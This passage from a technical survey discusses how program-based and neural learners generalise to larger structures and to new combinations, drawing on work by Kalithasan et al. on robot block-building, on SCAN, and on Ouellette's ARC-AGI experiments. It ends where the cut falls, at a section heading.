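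The theorem can't explain how a robot learns towers from three demonstrations. Even if the learner had only one candidate program, the formula would require 30 examples to establish that it was accurate. Learning from three examples works when the prior already favours the right program.

The theorem also covers only test cases from the training distribution, because $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on that distribution. For example, the capped loop "repeat min(height, 5): place, up" builds correct towers of three, four and five blocks, but builds only five blocks when asked for seven. Neither 169 nor 169,000 demonstrations at heights three to five could reveal this error. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a version of the bound that is tighter for shorter programs, but it also applies only to the training distribution.

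Solomonoff's method has a guarantee without this restriction. Sterkenburg shows that on any sequence, the method's total extra loss compared with a given program is at most $-\log_2$ of that program's prior weight. If the true program has 12 bits and is always right, the method can give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 12 times. The guarantee limits the number of such mistakes but not their timing, so one could come at the sixth block, immediately after the demonstrations end. The guarantee also assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after each prediction, which a robot building its first seven-block tower does not.

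The capped loop is less probable only because it is longer. It has six symbols instead of four, and the six extra bits make it 64 times less probable under the prior. A short-program prior gets the seven-block tower right because the true concept happens to be short in this language.

### Short in which language?

Logic does not guarantee that true concepts are short. The "no free lunch" theorems make this precise. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that an unknown function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict its value at 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these examples, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers. Averaged over all these functions, no prediction method does better than chance.

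If numbers wrap round after 18, both $x$ and $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fit the examples, though most people would guess $x$. Restricting the learner to straight lines, $a_1x + a_0$, leaves 361 functions, including $x$, and restricting it to the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$ leaves another 361, including the cubic that fits. The finite-class bound is the same for both sets because they are the same size, but a small set of hypotheses is useful only if it contains the right one.

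Experience can't fully settle the matter either. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument applies to whole problems, so without some prior assumption, any number of past problems leaves every possibility open for the next one. A designer therefore can't justify assuming straight lines solely because they worked on earlier problems.

Goldblum and colleagues reply that an average over all possible problems is irrelevant in practice. Nearly all possible datasets are incompressible noise, but real ones are highly structured. They showed this by compressing the labels of real datasets to well below the size that random labels would need. A learner that prefers compressible answers can therefore do well on real problems. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that real data are structured but ask in which language the data are supposed to be simple.

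The choice of language can reverse which of two programs the prior favours. Suppose the robot's arm reaches only five blocks high, so its programmer supplies a symbol "size" that means "the height, but at most five". The capped loop is then "repeat size: place, up", which has four symbols. If the true height takes three symbols to express, the correct loop has six. The prior then favours the wrong program by 64 to 1, although the demonstrations are the same.

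Any general-purpose language can run programs from another through an interpreter, so a concept's shortest program in one language is longer than its shortest program in the other by at most the length of the interpreter. Solomonoff noticed an early form of this result, now called the invariance theorem. But an interpreter may take thousands of bits, so the theorem doesn't help a learner choose between programs of 12 and 18 bits. Sterkenburg adds that every predictor a computer can run favours short descriptions in some language, so calling a learner biased towards simplicity means little until someone specifies the language.

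Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring a program's length given everything the learner can already access, such as software libraries and stored data. They prove that another predictor can then do substantially better only if its code contains additional information about the data. On this view, a designer who puts "repeat" and "height" into a DSL is giving the learner information about towers. But the proof concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run. Sterkenburg argues that any practical approximation loses the universal guarantee, so designers must choose a bias and work out when it is appropriate.

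A preference for simplicity can also do harm. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to difficult problems tend to rely on superficial features that work only in the training context. If all the towers in training were red and nothing else was, "red" would be a shorter definition of a tower than any description of how its blocks are arranged. The paper recommends distrusting such simple solutions and uses a deliberately small network to detect them.

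### Networks prefer simple functions too

A preference for simplicity is not enough for extrapolation, because neural networks have one too and still extrapolate poorly. Goldblum and colleagues tested language models on number sequences from short formulas that combined the number 2 and the position $i$ using addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, $(2+i) \times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. The larger versions of the model showed this most strongly.

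GPT-3 could have learned its preference for simple sequences from its training text, so they also tested an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. It too produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than complicated ones, so some of the bias must come from the architecture and how its weights are initialized.

Mingard and colleagues measured how much this bias matters in networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output, which allows 128 input combinations and $2^{128}$ possible functions. With random weights, a network's chance of computing a function fell roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, which they measured by compressing its list of 128 outputs. They then trained networks on 64 of the input combinations and tested them on the other 64. The networks did well when the target function was simple, while a learner that picked at random among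 all functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the simplicity bias in some networks by starting them with larger random weights, and these networks did worse on simple targets. The weaker bias still made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. The published version of the paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), concludes that the usual bias is exactly strong enough to cancel this growth. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examines different types of image task separately, instead of assuming that the bias helps equally with all of them.

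These experiments help to explain why networks generalise within their training distribution, but they provide little evidence about larger cases. A short description of the 128 outputs of a seven-input function does not determine what the outputs should be when an eighth input is added. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it an open question whether the bias of networks extends to short programs in general.

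Networks and programs can thus both favour simple hypotheses and still disagree outside the training data. The ReLU networks of the previous section continued $x^2$ as a straight line, while in a language with multiplication the whole curve is just "x times x". For the tower, the program uses a loop that takes 12 bits to write at any height but runs for more steps as the tower grows, whereas one pass through a transformer always has the same number of layers. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer's limited computation on each input rules out many short algorithms that would generalise well.

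## How much accuracy does each kind of learner lose on larger structures?

A correct loop for building towers should build a seven-block tower as reliably as a five-block one, apart from errors in the networks that carry out its steps. Kalithasan and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm on 15 kinds of block structure, comparing their program-based learner with a purely neural network and two language models that write programs.

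In a revised version of their paper, the program-based learner received three demonstrations of each structure in sizes from three to five, then built the same structures in sizes from four to seven. Size means the height of a tower, the length of a row or the number of steps in a staircase. On the larger set, the learner's intersection over union (IoU) was 7.27% lower for simple structures and 5.74% lower for complex ones, in relative terms. The neural network's IoU was 63.25% and 74.72% lower, respectively, even though a perfect selector picked out the right blocks for it. These numbers changed between versions of the paper.

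Nine of the structures are simple: rows, columns, towers and diagonals, all straight lines of blocks. The other six (a cross, two kinds of staircase, a pyramid, an arch bridge and a square boundary) are complex because each contains a simple structure.

The program-based learner clearly lost less accuracy on larger structures. How much of this advantage came from having a program is less clear, because the two learners also differed in their training data, their building operations and their accuracy on small structures.

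### From a demonstration to a program

The program-based learner needs working primitives before it can learn a structure. It learns block colours and types from simple instructions, then directions such as "left" and "top" from longer ones. Its head-moving network was trained on 5,000 builds of twin towers. The training method resembles the one Kalithasan describes for the group's earlier robot in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Programs for Language-Guided Robotic Manipulation*.

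Learning a new structure then takes three stages. In the Sketch stage, the language model GPT-4 turns the instruction into a function signature, meaning the function's name and its inputs, such as the height and the blocks to use. An image network finds those blocks in the scene. The function has no body yet, so the robot can't build the structure.

In the Plan stage, the robot searches for a sequence of actions that reproduces the demonstration. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences and concentrates on the opening actions that have scored best so far. Placing a block earns a reward equal to the IoU between the resulting scene and the matching scene in the demonstration, while moving the head earns none. For a tower of three blocks, the best sequence is place, up, place, up, place.

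Rewarding each placement makes the search easier because the score shows after each block whether the plan is working so far. If a plan earned a score only when the structure was finished, one with nine good placements and one bad one could score as low as a random plan. In the abstract of a version listed for ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, Kalithasan and colleagues say that earlier searches through large program spaces lacked this kind of guidance.

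The search can also use any structure in the library as a single action. With towers in the library, the plan for a four-step staircase has seven actions:

```
tower of 1, right, tower of 2, right, tower of 3, right, tower of 4
```

Building the same staircase block by block takes at least 19 actions, because the robot must place ten blocks and move the head at least once between placements. With ten choices at each step, there would be ten million possible sequences of seven actions and ten quintillion of 19. The revised version also uses a trained network to prune the choices.

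Two features of the reward favour plans that are easy to generalise. One is discounting, which makes a reward worth less the later it comes. Suppose each step reduces the value of later rewards by 10% and each correct placement earns 1. Building a three-block tower one block at a time then earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 = 2.47, while a single call to the tower program earns all 3 at once. The other is a small bonus the search gives for repeating actions already in the plan, because repetition is easy to turn into a loop.

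In the Generalize stage, GPT-4 receives the plan and writes a Python function that should reproduce it. For the staircase, the prompt contains the seven actions above, the input "n = 4" and the first line of a function called "staircase". GPT-4 has to infer that each tower is one taller than the one before and that the last one has height n.

A function that listed the seven actions would reproduce the plan as well as a loop would. With one demonstration, whether GPT-4 writes a loop or a list therefore depends on what it learned from existing code and text. Kalithasan and colleagues also gave it plans from three demonstrations, which rules out a single list if the sizes differ. The learner doesn't explicitly calculate program length at this stage, so its bias toward short, general programs comes partly from the search and partly from GPT-4.

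Whether the program for a pyramid generalises depends on how the search plans the pyramid. If the plan is a stack of rows, GPT-4 can infer how the row length changes from one level to the next, and its program works for other heights. If the plan is block by block, that pattern is hard to find in the long series of placements and moves, and the resulting program fails to generalise. Both plans rebuild the demonstrated pyramid, so a test at that size could not distinguish them. Kalithasan and colleagues report that language models usually find general programs more easily from plans made of known structures.

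### The learners it competed against

The purely neural network is modeled on StructDiffusion, Liu and colleagues' system, which starts from random positions and refines them all together. In the first version of the comparison, from April 2024, the network trained on 25,000 demonstrations of each structure. Kalithasan and colleagues scored it by drawing the blocks at the positions it predicted, so dropping a block or knocking over a tower could not lower its score.

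In other ways, the comparison disadvantaged the network. In the first version, it had no discriminator, the additional network that StructDiffusion uses to reject bad arrangements, because Kalithasan and colleagues lacked a suitable annotated dataset. But Liu and colleagues had found that without a discriminator their system still produced invalid arrangements, especially for lines, and all nine simple structures are lines. They had also made the discriminator's bad examples automatically, by moving objects out of place in correct arrangements, so a similar dataset for blocks would probably have been feasible.

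The revised version tested the neural network with and without the perfect object selector. A scene can contain blocks that the instruction does not call for, so a learner can choose the wrong blocks or put the right ones in the wrong place. The selector prevents the first error. The drops of 63.25% and 74.72% are for the network with the selector, so they come from placement errors.

StructDiffusion could also have trouble with longer structures because it learns a separate list of numbers for each position in its input sequence. If the block-building version does the same, a sixth or seventh block could occupy a position whose numbers were never trained.

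The other two competitors were GPT-4 and GPT-4V, which also accepts images. Both are also program-based learners, because they write programs in the same DSL as the main learner. They have access to the programs learned so far, but they write the new program directly, without searching for a plan.

In the first version, GPT-4 received the demonstration as a list of relations, such as which block was on top of which, and its scenes contained only the blocks it needed. GPT-4V received pictures that also showed other blocks. Neither model checked its program by running it and comparing the result with the demonstration.

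In the revised version, IoU on larger complex structures fell by 53.87% for GPT-4 and 41.64% for GPT-4V, compared with 5.74% for the learner with the search. Evidently, a program does not protect against a size shift if the program is wrong. GPT-4 and GPT-4V date from 2023, and newer language models write code much more reliably, so these two results are weak evidence about current models.

### Small drops and low starting points

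The first version of the paper gives the scores used to calculate its relative drops. Its ordinary tests used structures of sizes three to six, and its tests on larger structures used sizes four to seven.

| Learner | Structures | IoU, ordinary sizes | IoU, larger sizes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program-based | Simple | 0.82 | 0.75 | 8.5% |
| Program-based | Complex | 0.81 | 0.70 | 13.6% |
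| Purely neural | Simple | 0.40 | 0.24 | 40% |
| Purely neural | Complex | 0.34 | 0.15 | 56% |

The neural network's relative drops are more than four times as large as the program-based learner's. In absolute terms, the network lost only roughly twice as much (0.16 and 0.19, compared with 0.07 and 0.11). The relative gap is larger because the network started with less than half the program-based learner's score.

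The network's starting IoU of 0.40 is low, equivalent to a square block that is 43% of its width out of place. Kalithasan and colleagues write that existing approaches can learn concepts up to the sizes in their data but fail on larger ones, but this network had not learned even the familiar sizes well. Its drop therefore gives little indication of how a network that had learned to build five blocks accurately would do on seven.

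The revised version reports larger drops in accuracy for the network and smaller ones for the program-based learner. In the first version, the program-based learner lost more accuracy on complex structures than on simple ones, but in the revised version it lost slightly less. It lost far less than the network in both versions, though the size of the gap depends on the details of the experiment.

The first version also reports two different sets of scores for what appear to be the same conditions, without explaining the difference. In its table of size shifts, the program-based learner has an IoU of 0.82 on simple structures of ordinary size and 0.81 on complex ones. In its comparison with the language models, the learner scores 0.94 and 0.70. These differences of 0.12 and 0.11 are at least as large as the losses of 0.07 and 0.11 that the paper attributes to larger sizes, so the drop of 8.5%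 is best read as "small" rather than as a precise measurement.

### Correct programs with misplaced blocks

In the revised version, program accuracy was 1.00 on simple structures, but IoU on them still fell from 0.96 to 0.89 when the sizes increased.

The programs were correct, so the extra loss of accuracy probably came from the neural parts of the system, which recognise the blocks and move the head. This is an inference, because the scores do not distinguish between blocks that were badly placed, wrongly chosen, or shifted in the simulator.

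Would a small, steady drift be enough to explain the loss? Suppose each move of the head shifts the next block sideways by the same amount. In a line of $n$ blocks, the average block is then $(n-1)/2$ shifts out of place. With equal numbers of structures at each size, this average is 1.5 shifts for sizes three to five and 2.25 for sizes four to seven. For small errors, the loss in IoU is about twice the displacement as a fraction of the block's width, so it should grow by half:

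$$0.04 \times \frac{2.25}{1.5} = 0.06$$

This rough model predicts an IoU of 0.94, but the measured score was 0.89, which is 0.11 below a perfect score. Drift at a constant rate would account for less than a third of the additional loss. Either the moves became less accurate on larger structures, or another kind of error, such as choosing the wrong block, became more common.

Kalithasan and colleagues had tried to prevent the first of these problems by training directions on long sequences of instructions, so that the network would learn "placement of objects at a height much above the tabletop".

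This precaution makes it harder to classify the seven-block tower as in or out of distribution. GPT-4 wrote the tower program from smaller examples, so the program had to extrapolate to more blocks. But if the twin towers in the earlier training were tall enough, that height was already within the head-moving network's training range.

### What happens when a tower becomes a rewot

GPT-4 might write a loop because it knows the word "tower", without learning anything from the demonstrations, so Kalithasan and colleagues also ran the tests with reversed names. In the first version, these were the scores at ordinary sizes, with the simple structures before the slash and the complex ones after it:

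| Learner | Names | Program accuracy | IoU | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With plan search | Normal | 1.00 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.70 | 0.000009 / 0.19 |
| With plan search | Reversed | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.12 / 0.05 |
| GPT-4 | Normal | 0.78 / 0 | 0.78 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.41 |
| GPT-4 | Reversed | 0.22 / 0 | 0.41 / 0.01 | 0.30 / 0.86 |
| GPT-4V | Normal | 0.78 / 0 | 0.55 / 0.32 | 0.001 / 0.16 |
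| GPT-4V | Reversed | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.14 | 1.0 / 0.49 |

There are only nine simple structures and six complex ones, so a single program changes accuracy by 11 percentage points on the simple set and 17 on the complex set. The learner with plan search wrote correct programs for all nine simple structures under their normal names and for six of them under the reversed names. GPT-4 fell from seven to two, and GPT-4V from seven to none.

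The language models clearly relied on the names, and so did the learner with plan search, to a lesser degree. The search uses the scenes in the demonstration, where a rewot looks exactly like a tower. But GPT-4 writes the final program, and its prompt includes the function's name. The name "staircase" may help GPT-4 recognise the pattern in a plan more than "esacriats" does. This test may understate the effect of names, since a language model can sometimes recognise a word spelled backwards.

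The revised version found smaller effects, with drops ranging from 12% to 30% among the learners that write programs.

Neither language model wrote a correct program for any complex structure, even with the normal names. Kalithasan and colleagues attribute most of these failures to logical mistakes, programs that did not generalise, and commands in the wrong format. A format error counts as zero for program accuracy, even if the model got the structure right.

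The three measures do not always agree. On complex structures with normal names, GPT-4V had a slightly lower squared error than the learner with plan search, but less than half that learner's IoU and no correct programs. One program that sends blocks far across the table can dominate the average squared error, but its effect on the average IoU is limited because IoU cannot fall below zero. Reversing the names of the complex structures improved the IoU and squared error of the learner with plan search, although fewer of its programs were correct. With six structures, these disagreements may be due to chance.

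### Was the comparison fair?

In the revised version, training covered structures of sizes three to five and the test covered sizes four to seven, so only sizes six and seven were outside the training range. If the test contained equally many structures of each size, half of them were of sizes included in training.

This overlap could hide a larger loss by the program-based learner. If it kept its usual IoU of 0.96 on simple structures of sizes four and five, it must have scored 0.82 on sizes six and seven to average 0.89. Its relative drop on the new sizes would then be 15%, about twice the reported 7.27%.

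The neural network's loss can't all be a failure to extrapolate, because some of it came from structures within its training range. If the network had kept its usual score on the familiar half of the test, sizes four and five, and scored zero on the rest, its relative drop would have been 50%. The measured drops were 63.25% and 74.72%. With equal numbers at each size, the network must therefore have done worse on sizes four and five than on its ordinary test, which also included the easier size three.

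The first version of the paper does not report scores for each size, so it is unclear how much of the drop occurs at sizes six and seven. It also does not include a second network trained on sizes up to seven as a control.

For some complex structures, the size range was also narrower than it sounds. The first version's larger scenes held at most 22 blocks, so the staircase tests stopped at six steps, which need 21 blocks. Seven steps need 28.

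The primitives also complicate the comparison, because the program-based learner starts with a network that can move the head one block in a given direction. It only has to find the right order of moves, whereas the neural baseline has to predict final coordinates. A large part of the program-based learner's advantage could come from the head and its moves, whether or not it uses a program.

The first version has no comparison with a network trained to choose the next head move or placement using the same primitives. If such a network still failed at seven blocks, this would be stronger evidence for the value of an explicit loop, but if it succeeded, more of the credit would go to the primitives.

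The structures also suit the DSL unusually well, because Kalithasan and colleagues define them with programs that use the same head moves and placements as the learner. Every target therefore has a short program that the learner can express. This is reasonable for towers and staircases, which people also describe by repetition, but it means the small drops in accuracy apply to concepts for which the designer has already supplied suitable operations.

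However, the neural network had more data. It had 25,000 demonstrations of each structure in the first version, while the program-based learner could work from one to three. A shortage of examples is therefore unlikely to explain the network's poor results, though its missing discriminator and general weakness on small structures might still do so.

These objections cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on its direction. For straight lines of blocks, the learner with plan search found correct programs, and its remaining errors were small. The drops of 63% and 75% come from one neural design in one experiment, so they aren't reliable estimates for neural networks in general.

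### Other tests with more objects

Mao and colleagues' Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner answers questions about images by translating each question into a program and running it on the objects in the image. Its filter operation treats every object the same way, so a scene with ten objects requires no more parameters than a scene with three. After training on scenes with few objects and simple questions, the learner handled more complex scenes and questions, while the accuracy of all the competing systems dropped significantly. This agrees with the block-building experiments, but the questions became more complex along with the scenes, so the test combines a size shift with a composition shift.

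The group's earlier robot, which also combined symbolic reasoning with neural representations of objects, is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Kalithasan reports that it handled instructions of different lengths and scenes with different numbers of objects, and that it outperformed existing systems most clearly in tests of generalisation.

Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025) fine-tuned language models to arrange objects on a grid using artificial instructions, then tested them on both artificial and human-written instructions. The models generalised well on simple tasks but did significantly worse on complex ones. Because the wording of the instructions also changed, this result can't be counted among the measured drops for larger structures.

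Purely neural networks can sometimes handle more objects than they saw in training. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* examined networks that generate pictures of simple solids by diffusion, the general method StructDiffusion uses to place objects. Some of these networks could generate more objects than their training pictures contained, a form of length generalisation, and others could not.

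The successful networks had what the paper calls local conditional scores. A diffusion network repeatedly adjusts a noisy image, and the score determines the direction of each adjustment. If the score is local, the adjustment to one part of the image depends on only a few other pixels and a few parts of the request. The network can then draw an object much the same way whether the picture contains three objects or seven. When the researchers forced a failing network to use local scores, it could generate the longer scenes.

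This intervention changed one property of a network and restored the missing ability, so it is better evidence about the cause than a comparison between two unrelated systems. It also suggests that the block-building network, StructDiffusion, may have failed because it relates every object to every other object. Each additional block can therefore affect where the network puts all the rest, although the right place for a block in a tower depends only on the block directly beneath it.

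## Does the same gap appear when known operations are combined in new ways?

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced the SCAN dataset to test how learners handle composition shifts (new combinations of familiar parts). SCAN contains 20,910 short commands, and the learner has to translate each command into its sequence of actions. For example, "walk after jump twice" means jump, jump, walk. The commands use only 13 words, and the sequences use only six actions.

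Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations. When they held back a random fifth of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of them correctly. They then removed every command containing "jump" from the training set, except "jump" on its own. The networks still saw the other verbs in every kind of combination, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The best network translated 1.2% of the combinations with "jump", such as "jump twice", correctly.

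The same experiment with "turn left" gave much higher accuracy, 90.3%. Many other commands involve a left turn ("walk left" means turn left, then walk), so that action appeared in many training contexts, while the jump action appeared in only one. When Lake and Baroni added eight combined "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy rose to 38%, and with 32 it reached 88%. The network became reliable on a verb only after training on it in enough combinations, so it evidently had no rule for "twice" that worked with any verb.

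Lake and Baroni also trained networks on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that need 24 to 48, which mixes a composition shift with a size shift. The best network scored 20.8%. Its score rose to 60.2% when they forced it to produce a sequence of the right length, so some of its errors came from stopping at the wrong point.

### Learning the rules as a program

Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, trained a network to write down the rules of a small language instead of translating its commands. In slightly simplified form, three of the rules for SCAN are:

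```
jump       →  JUMP
x twice    →  [x] [x]
x after y  →  [y] [x]
```

The computer translates whatever is inside the brackets using the same rules. The rule for "twice" has a variable in place of the verb, so it works for "jump" once the learner has the one-word rule for "jump".

The network received 100 examples from the SCAN training set and proposed complete sets of rules. The computer ran each set on the examples and accepted the first one that reproduced them all. If none passed within 20 seconds, the network tried again with a different 100 examples. This learner scored 100% on the random, length and "jump" tests, and on one that withheld the phrase "around right" from training. When Nye and colleagues used the network's most probable set of rules without checking it, the scores ranged from 0% to 13.3%.

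The network had an advantage because it had trained on about nine million random rule systems from a family that includes SCAN's. But this training was not enough by itself, since a purely neural network that trained on the same broad family and translated commands directly got less than 1% of the test commands right.

The program-based learner also handled more complicated rule systems than those it was trained on, though its accuracy fell as the number of rules grew. In a simpler artificial language, it was trained on systems with two to four rules for combining words. It then scored 96.0% on systems with seven such rules and 77.5% on systems with 13, while the direct translator scored 58.5% and 53.0%.

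The system in *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) has less built-in knowledge of the language. It learns from input-output pairs to recognise symbols, arrange them in a tree, and write a small program for the meaning of each one. It too scored 100% on four SCAN tests. Its results on two other benchmarks, PCFG and HINT, are more informative because the competing neural models were stronger there. PCFG involves working out the result of nested string-editing commands, and HINT involves working out the value of a handwritten arithmetic expression.

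| Benchmark | What is new in the test | Transformer | Recursive Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCFG | Combinations of functions | 96% | 100% |
| PCFG | More functions per command | 85% | 100% |
| HINT | Expressions, within the trained lengths and values | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| HINT | Longer expressions | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| HINT | Larger values | 10.9% | 83.2% |
| HINT | Longer expressions and larger values | 19.0% | 58.2% |

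The transformer did as well as the program-based learner on new arithmetic expressions of familiar length and value. A large gap between them appeared when the values went beyond those in training.

A learner with symbolic operations can score perfectly on SCAN and still fail on other benchmarks. NeSS, a 2020 system that combines a neural network with a stack machine, also scores 100% on SCAN. When Li, Zhu and colleagues adapted it to the other two benchmarks, it scored almost zero on both, partly because its operations could not express the string-editing functions that take two arguments.

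### SCAN in the age of language models

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a language model can solve SCAN when its prompt includes eight examples of splitting a long command into shorter ones and 14 examples of translating commands. According to a review, *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7% with a standard prompt and 99.7% with prompting methods of this kind. The model could evidently combine the parts, but only when given the strategy of splitting commands up.

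Ordinary training on short examples still generalizes poorly to longer ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two small language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on the shorter SCAN commands. The models correctly translated only 12% and 18% of the longer commands. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for complete translations, raised accuracy to about 23% at best.

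More varied training examples can make a larger difference. On COGS, where models translate English sentences into logical forms, *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports that a transformer's accuracy on new sentence structures rose from about 2% to above 90% when its training covered more types of structure. Training on many small artificial languages can also help purely neural networks, but *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) argues that this approach has systematic limits.

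### Seven new grid puzzles

A SCAN command names the operations to combine, but in an ARC-AGI puzzle the learner sees only coloured grids and must infer the operations. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) compared several learners on puzzles of this kind, using generated data so that the training examples were known exactly.

The 14 training tasks use operations that flip a grid, shift its contents by one cell (right, up or down) or turn every coloured cell green. Six tasks use one of these operations, and eight use two, such as a shift to the right followed by a horizontal flip. The seven test tasks combine the operations in other ways. None computes the same function as a training task, so they also meet the stricter condition Pruthi and colleagues proposed, that a new combination should have new overall behaviour.

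Ouellette's own program-based learner is called GridCoder2. It consists of a transformer, trained from scratch, and a search through programs in a DSL of 34 primitives. Each one does very little, such as comparing each cell with a colour or writing colours to a list of positions, so even turning the coloured cells green would take several instructions. GridCoder2 builds a program one instruction at a time:

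1. The transformer reads the input and target grids and proposes possible next instructions, each with a probability.
2. The computer adds these to a queue of unfinished programs, ordered by the product of their instructions' probabilities.
3. It takes the most probable program from the queue and runs its latest instruction.
4. If the result matches the target, the search ends. Otherwise, the transformer reads the result along with the earlier grids, and the cycle repeats.

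Running each instruction can turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. Suppose the task is to flip a grid horizontally and then shift it to the right, a combination absent from training. After the computer runs the flip, only the shift to the right remains, which is one of the training tasks. This is probably part of why the method can handle new combinations.

The transformer's first choice of instruction is often wrong, and these errors compound over a program. The queue lets the search return to an instruction that the transformer ranked second or third.

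For the purely neural method in the comparison, Ouellette used Omni-ARC, the runner-up in a 2024 ARC-AGI competition. Omni-ARC first trains a language model on many grid tasks. For each test task, it then trains the model further on that task's example pairs, which is called test-time fine-tuning, and stores the changes in a small set of extra weights called a LoRA adapter. The adapted model predicts the output grid several times, and Omni-ARC submits the most frequent answer.

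Each task gets its own adapter. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) found that sharing one adapter across ARC-AGI tasks reduced accuracy. In *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), another ARC-AGI system, the extra training took only 12 seconds per task for one language model and 51 for another, on a single graphics card.

For a controlled comparison, Ouellette trained the language model on the 14 tasks from random weights instead of its pretrained ones. Ouellette also tested GridCoder1, an earlier program search that never runs unfinished programs; GridCoder2's transformer without the search; and an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, in which a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, repeatedly rewrites a Python program to improve its score. Each learner attempted ten instances of each test task, with three minutes per instance. The bottom row gives the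 median over five runs of the whole test.

| Test task | GridCoder2 | GridCoder1 | Transformer without search | Test-time fine-tuning | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift right, turn green | 100% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Flip horizontally, shift right | 80% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Shift up and right | 100% | 70% | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| Rotate by 180 degrees | 100% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
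| Flip horizontally, shift right, flip vertically | 70% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turn green, shift up and right | 60% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Shift left | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| All tasks | 80% | 43% | 10% | 10% | 14% |

The clearest comparison is between GridCoder2 and the same transformer without search. Both use the same weights and run each instruction, but GridCoder2 solves 80% and the transformer without search solves 10%. As in the SCAN experiment of Nye and colleagues, a network that writes programs does not by itself extrapolate much better than one that predicts answers directly. Most of the gain comes from trying many programs and checking them.

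GridCoder1 fell behind mainly on the last three tasks, where it solved 3% of instances and GridCoder2 solved 60%. Feedback from running each instruction may explain the difference, but GridCoder1 also uses a different DSL with more specialised, higher-level operations, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of feedback.

AlphaEvolve solved only the shift to the left. On the first task, it quickly found the colour change but never found the shift. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, so this result is weak evidence about what stronger models could do with the same method.

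GridCoder2 had one important advantage over test-time fine-tuning, because its training examples came with the correct program, broken into instructions, while the fine-tuned network saw only grids. The fine-tuned network had the advantage of more data, training on 800,000 pairs of grids compared with 200,000 for GridCoder2.

GridCoder2's successes also include programs that solve the test grid but would not work on every grid. Its training programs for shifting a grid to the right include a step that empties the leftmost column, because nothing moves into it. On one test grid, that column was already empty, and GridCoder2 left the step out. Ouellette regards this as an efficient solution, and it is for that grid. On a grid with coloured cells in the leftmost column, the same program would wrongly leave them in place.

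### From 10% to 90% with pretraining

Ouellette then restored what the controlled comparison had removed. With pretrained weights and the usual data augmentation (extra training tasks made by flipping or rotating the grids of existing ones), test-time fine-tuning solved 90% of the same test instances. That is more than GridCoder2. Removing the ingredients again gave these results:

| Pretrained weights | Data augmentation | Test-time fine-tuning | Success |
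|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 36% |
| No | No | Yes | 10% |

Augmentation accounts for the rise from 10% to 36%, and Ouellette found that it worked by turning some test tasks into training tasks. Mirroring both grids of each pair turns the training task "shift right" into "shift left", a test task on which success rose from 0% to 90%. Another training task shifts the grid up and then flips it vertically, which is the same as flipping it first and then shifting it down. Rotating both grids by 270 degrees turns this into "flip horizontally, then shift right", a test task on which success rose from 10% to 70%.

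These two tasks account for 15 of the 18 additional instances the network solved. The other three were in "shift right, turn green", which no flip or rotation of a training task can produce, so augmentation may also have helped a little in some other way.

Pretraining had the largest effect. The 180-degree rotation is a useful case because flipping or rotating the grids of the training tasks cannot produce it. The network solved none of the ten instances without pretrained weights, even with augmentation and test-time fine-tuning, but solved seven with pretrained weights. The language model had probably been trained on code for rotating, flipping and shifting tables of numbers before Ouellette's experiment.

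But pretrained knowledge was of limited use without extra training on each task. The pretrained model solved 10% of instances without test-time fine-tuning and 80% with it on the rotation and the two test tasks with three operations in the table above (excluding the shift to the left). Ouellette concludes that test-time fine-tuning mainly brings out knowledge the model already has, and reports no substantial evidence that it lets a model learn new kinds of task while being tested.

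The results could also mean that the model learned flips and shifts separately in pretraining and that fine-tuning helped it combine them for the first time, which would be genuine compositional generalisation. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which combinations occurred in the pretraining data. It would also help to test pretrained weights with fine-tuning but without augmentation, which is not among Ouellette's four variants.

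### What is new to a pretrained model?

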